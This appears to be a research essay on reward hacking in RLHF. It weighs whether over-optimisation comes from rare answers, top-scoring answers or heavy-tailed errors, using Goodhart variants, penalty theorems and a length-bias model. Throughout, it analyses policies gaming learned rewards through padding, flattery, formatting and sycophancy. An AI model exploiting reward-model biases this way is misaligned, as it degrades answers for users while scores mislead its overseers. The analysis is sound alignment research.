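Researchers often describe reward hacking as a failure in the tail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a typical version, in which strong optimisation pushes the policy towards text that the reward model's training data barely covered, where scores stop tracking quality. But the same survey says the most common form amplifies surface features that correlate with high scores, such as wordiness, flattery and formatting. Those features are ordinary, so whether they belong to the tail depends on how "tail" is defined.

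### Three meanings of "tail"

In this literature, the tail can be:

- the answers that rarely or never appear in the preference data
- the answers that get the highest scores
- the extreme end of the distribution of scoring errors, which is "heavy" if huge errors are far less rare than under a normal distribution.

Reward hacking can arise from small errors on common answers, and rare answers don't always lead to it. If half of the base model's answers contain a caveat and the reward model wrongly adds one point for it, most of the top-scoring answers will contain one. A garbled summary is rare, but it does no harm if its score is low, because optimisation doesn't favour it.

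According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, two of which correspond to the first two meanings of "tail". Regressional Goodhart occurs because choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. For example, a team that drafts basketball players by height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggests (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). This requires only high scores, so it can happen even when every player is of a familiar kind.

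Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In RLHF, these cases correspond to rare answers. Sometimes the measure was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a slight curve. At other times the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

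Causal Goodhart covers interventions that change the measure but not the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer is similar. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents who respond to the measure. For example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

Heavy-tailed error affects how much damage the four kinds do, but is not a fifth kind itself. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or actively harmful.

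### Can a small average error do much harm?

The best argument for blaming rare answers is that a policy can choose from vastly more answers than any dataset contains, so a reward model can be right about almost all of them and still overrate a few. Suppose it correctly scores nearly every answer 0, but one answer in 10,000 deserves −2 and gets 12. The average error is only 0.0014 points, and a test on a few thousand pairs might not include any of the overrated answers. With a KL coefficient of β = 1, the optimal policy would still produce overrated answers 94% of the time, while best-of-16 would return one only 0.16% of the time.

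In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models with different shares of the training labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

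The researchers also varied the answers they used to measure accuracy. Sampling these from the model they were about to optimise did not consistently improve the predictions. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test compared top-ranked answers with middling ones. For best-of-N, it did so when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. This suggests that under strong optimisation, errors among high-scoring answers matter more than whether the test answers resemble the policy's own. However, the reward models differed only in random label errors, so the experiment is little help in understanding consistent biases.

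*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The learned reward must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the learned reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, autonomous cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely. Average speed had looked like a sensible measure because human drivers almost never do this.

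If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, they prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × (learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the policy's answers, while KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. An answer that has become a million times more likely therefore counts as about 14 in the KL average and about a million in the χ² average. Penalising χ² keeps the policy away from answers that are rare under π₀ much more strictly than penalising KL does.

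Their RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as the source of the true reward. The true reward averaged 16.4 for the base policy and 9.2 after training without a penalty. It reached 16.8 with the best KL penalty setting and 16.9 with the best χ² setting. The experiment shows that some penalty was necessary, but it hardly favours χ², because the difference between the penalties is smaller than the spread between KL runs.

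The definition also partly determines the answer. The covariance rule implies that if the learned and true rewards correlate positively among answers to the same prompt, weak optimisation pressure raises the true reward. Under this definition, reward hacking can then begin only after the policy has moved some distance from its starting point. A policy that improves overall never counts as hacking its reward, even if it adds a lot of useless length.

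### Excellent answers and merely great ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, locate the problem among high scores. They blame over-optimisation on reward models that cannot reliably distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. Their theorem assumes that the learned reward is a function f of the true reward, and that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the base model's answers. With β as the optimisation pressure, the ideal policy's average true reward is then

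β / (exp(β) − 1) × ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) × exp(β × u) du

where u is a learned score and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the answers with that score. The KL divergence does not depend on f, so the formula compares reward models at equal distances from the base model.

The factor exp(β × u) gives most of the weight to high-scoring answers. At β = 10, the top-scoring 10% of answers make up 63% of the policy's output, and the bottom half make up 0.7%. The researchers calculate that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly still gives nearly the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

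However, under these assumptions, confusing excellent answers with great ones cannot explain why a policy becomes worse than its base model. Suppose the reward model reverses the order of the best 10% of answers and ranks the rest correctly. Under extreme optimisation pressure, the policy writes answers at the 90th percentile, which are much better than average. The reversal would have to cover more than half of all answers to push the policy below the base model's average.

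The theorem also leaves out the biases that cause most drift. In its setup, the reward model's score depends only on quality, so equally good answers get the same score whatever their length.

The experiments took "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored them with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote each rubric from the prompt, then refined it by comparing pairs of answers and adding criteria that separated them. For instance, two great answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 points out of 20. A new criterion, that the answer should call for urgent imaging, helped to separate them.

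The researchers trained Qwen3 8B Base with GRPO on the rubric scores. Win rates are against the finished Qwen3 8B.

| Rubric | Accuracy on pairs of stronger answers | Accuracy on pairs of weaker answers | Win rate on health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
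| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Ties count as errors, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics lasted much longer.

The results mostly support the idea that accuracy among strong answers matters, but in the last row the policy improved even though accuracy on stronger answers fell slightly. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could have biased the win rates, but scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

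A judge that uses a rubric can still be biased. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies exploited several biases that the researchers had planted in a rubric-based reward. Some of those policies' scores hardly fell on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, so a broad test can miss the damage.

### When huge errors defeat the KL penalty

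The strongest theorem concerns the third meaning of "tail". In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

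Suppose base-model scores are heavy-tailed under one reward model, where the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, but not under a second, where it is exp(−t). A policy copies the base model except that 1% of its answers score above 1,000, which adds about 10 points to the average. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 with the first reward model and about 10 with the second. If instead one answer in 10,000 scores above 100,000, the average again rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.002 with the first reward model and stays at about 10 with the second.

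If scoring errors cause those enormous scores, the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the true reward has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. Because random sampling rarely finds extremes, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would add 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 points to the average score.

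This is evidence against heavy tails in those two reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. Over-optimisation still occurs, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors are not independent of the true reward.

In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but on answers within one standard deviation of average it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and neither quality nor error has a heavy tail. Yet a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an answer that deserves 8. However strictly answers are selected by score, their average quality never rises more than one standard deviation above the base model's. If the errors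 were independent of quality, it would keep rising.

### A model in which the tail plays no part

A simpler model shows how far a constant bias can go without any kind of tail. Let each answer have a quality V and a length L. Among the base model's answers, both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent. The learned reward is

r = V + b × L

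The ideal policy weights each answer by exp(β × r). This moves the average quality to β and the average length to b × β, without changing the shape of either distribution. The learned reward therefore rises by

β + b × (b × β) = β × (1 + b²)

and length accounts for b²/(1 + b²) of the gain. The share is the same at every β. It is also the same for best-of-N, because on average length contributes this share of any given score. If b = 1, half of every gain in reward comes from length, whether the policy has barely moved or has moved a long way.

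If length is worthless, this is regressional Goodhart with length in the place of noise. Wen and colleagues use the same equations for random noise, with a numerical solution for accuracy. The solution also has a simple closed form. The reward model picks the better of two random answers with probability

1 − arctan(b) / π

so b = 1 means 75% accuracy. A reward model that looks fairly good on a benchmark can thus owe half of its gains to a useless feature.

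Now suppose that length does harm, so the true reward is V − c × L. It changes by

β × (1 − b × c)

and falls from the start if b × c is greater than 1. The reward model makes the same error per unit of length on average answers as on the longest ones, so the fall has nothing to do with rare answers, and high-scoring answers are no more misjudged than their length implies.

However, with b = 1 and c = 1.5, the reward model would score the truly better of two ordinary answers higher only 44% of the time. An accurate test would expose this immediately, and Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the model as a proxy. A reward model this bad can pass a test only if the test labels share its bias, which would happen if the same raters who overvalue length also labelled the test set.

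Because everything in this model is linear, the true reward cannot rise first and fall later. It can if the value of length levels off. Suppose each unit of length is worth 1 point only up to two standard deviations above average, and the reward model learns this relationship correctly but extrapolates it to longer answers. Only 2.3% of the base model's answers are that long, so the mistake would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify this as model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart.

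The table compares four possible true values of length, all with b = 1. The last four columns show the gain in true reward.

| β | Gain in learned reward | Answers past the two-deviation point | Length worthless | Length harmful (c = 1.5) | Useful up to the point, then worthless | Useful up to the point, then harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.93 | 1.78 |
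| 2 | 4 | 50% | 2.00 | −1.00 | 3.61 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 8 | 98% | 4.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

In the last column, each unit of length past the point lowers the true reward by 2 points. This is the only column where the true reward rises and then falls. Under weak optimisation pressure, optimising against either of the reward models that extrapolate too far achieves almost all of the predicted gain, while a constant bias loses half of the gain or lowers the true reward immediately.

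The earlier example with accuracy and padding produced the same rise and fall on familiar text, so this curve does not prove extrapolation. The early part of a run is more informative, since only a constant bias causes a large shortfall there.

### Which case fits each kind of drift?

Reward models' preference for length mostly fits the pattern of a constant bias towards something partly useful. On WebGPT, increased length accounted for most of the reward gain even under weak optimisation pressure, yet AI judges still preferred the trained policies' answers. Eisenstein and colleagues' Reddit summaries fit the levelling-off case better, because they grew well beyond the lengths in the data.

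Formatting is also consistent with a constant bias, and the answers involved are familiar. In the experiment with a few hundred planted pairs, lists were ordinary text, but comparisons between lists and plain text were missing. A comparison can therefore be rare in the preference data even when neither answer is rare.

Sycophancy comes closest to the case in which the true reward falls from the start, but only on some prompts. On the minority of Shapira and colleagues' questions where agreement scored higher, even slight optimisation made the answers worse if the user was wrong, while on the rest it made them better. A reward model can therefore correlate positively with the truth over a whole benchmark but negatively on a large minority of its prompts.

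Reward models' errors on hedged answers and on numerical confidence ratings have different explanations. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* penalised hedges whether the answer was right or wrong. This rule is too simple, which fits model insufficiency, but it fails on ordinary text rather than at an extreme. The rare-answer account fits numerical confidence ratings better, because preference datasets generally lack them.

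The garbled Reddit summaries remain the clearest case of failure on rare answers. No example of drift in ordinary chat answers clearly requires heavy-tailed errors to explain it, though few researchers have looked for such errors.

### What each diagnosis implies for collecting data

If rare answers are the problem, developers should collect comparisons between the policy's newest answers and ordinary ones, and repeat this as the policy changes. They should compare strong answers with each other if the problem is high-scoring answers. Strong answers are much easier to get from another model than from the base model, which rarely produces them, but the reward model can learn the wrong thing from another model's answers.

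Zhang and colleagues tested this with an ordinary reward model on health questions. When they trained the reward model on pairs written by the base policy, the resulting policy won 26.8% of comparisons and scored 0.304 on HealthBench. With pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 22.4% and scored 0.280. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left HealthBench at 0.303. The researchers suspect that the added pairs taught superficial features that an AI judge rewards. They used only 5,000 pairs of each kind, and note that other developers have succeeded with up to 20 million samples.

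For a constant bias, the most informative pairs are those that the reward model scores equally. In the model above, if length is worthless and two answers have the same score, the longer one must be worse, because its extra length made up for its lower quality. Votes on such pairs would reveal the bias at any score, so developers would not need extreme answers. In the levelling-off case, votes on ordinary pairs would reveal almost nothing, and developers would need pairs with very long answers.

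All of this assumes that the voters do not share the bias. If they do, developers need different instructions, more time for checking, or evidence other than votes.

Collecting more comparisons does little to protect against heavy-tailed errors, because the answers that cause the damage are too rare to sample. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Developers could therefore cap the score, but a cap would do little about a reward model that gives answers an extra point for using lists.

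### Is every bias a generalisation error anyway?

Defenders of the tail framing can reply that all these biases are failures to generalise. On this view, a reward model learns a shortcut that worked on its training pairs instead of learning what makes answers good. Ye and colleagues take this view, and their method for suppressing shortcuts improved accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. The preference for jargon fits this view well, since it led reward models to misjudge rewritten pairs that differed mainly in jargon.

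If "generalisation" covers these pairs, however, a failure to generalise need not occur in the tail. The rewritten answers were ordinary text, and a policy can exploit the bias while staying within the range of answers it already writes. A detector for unusual answers would not flag this, and a KL penalty would slow the drift only as much as it slows any other change.

The reply is also less convincing when the data never contained the information needed to tell relevant features from spurious ones. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions explain the same preferences however large the sample, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. They also define "spurious" relative to a particular set of answers. In the levelling-off case, length is relevant among the base model's answers but becomes spurious once nearly all of the policy's answers are past the point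 where extra length stops adding value.

In statistics, a model generalises well if it performs about as well on new cases as on its training cases. Suppose all raters overvalue length by the same amount, and a reward model predicts their votes perfectly on every possible pair of answers. The reward model has no generalisation error in predicting the votes, even in the tail, but optimising against it will still make answers too long.
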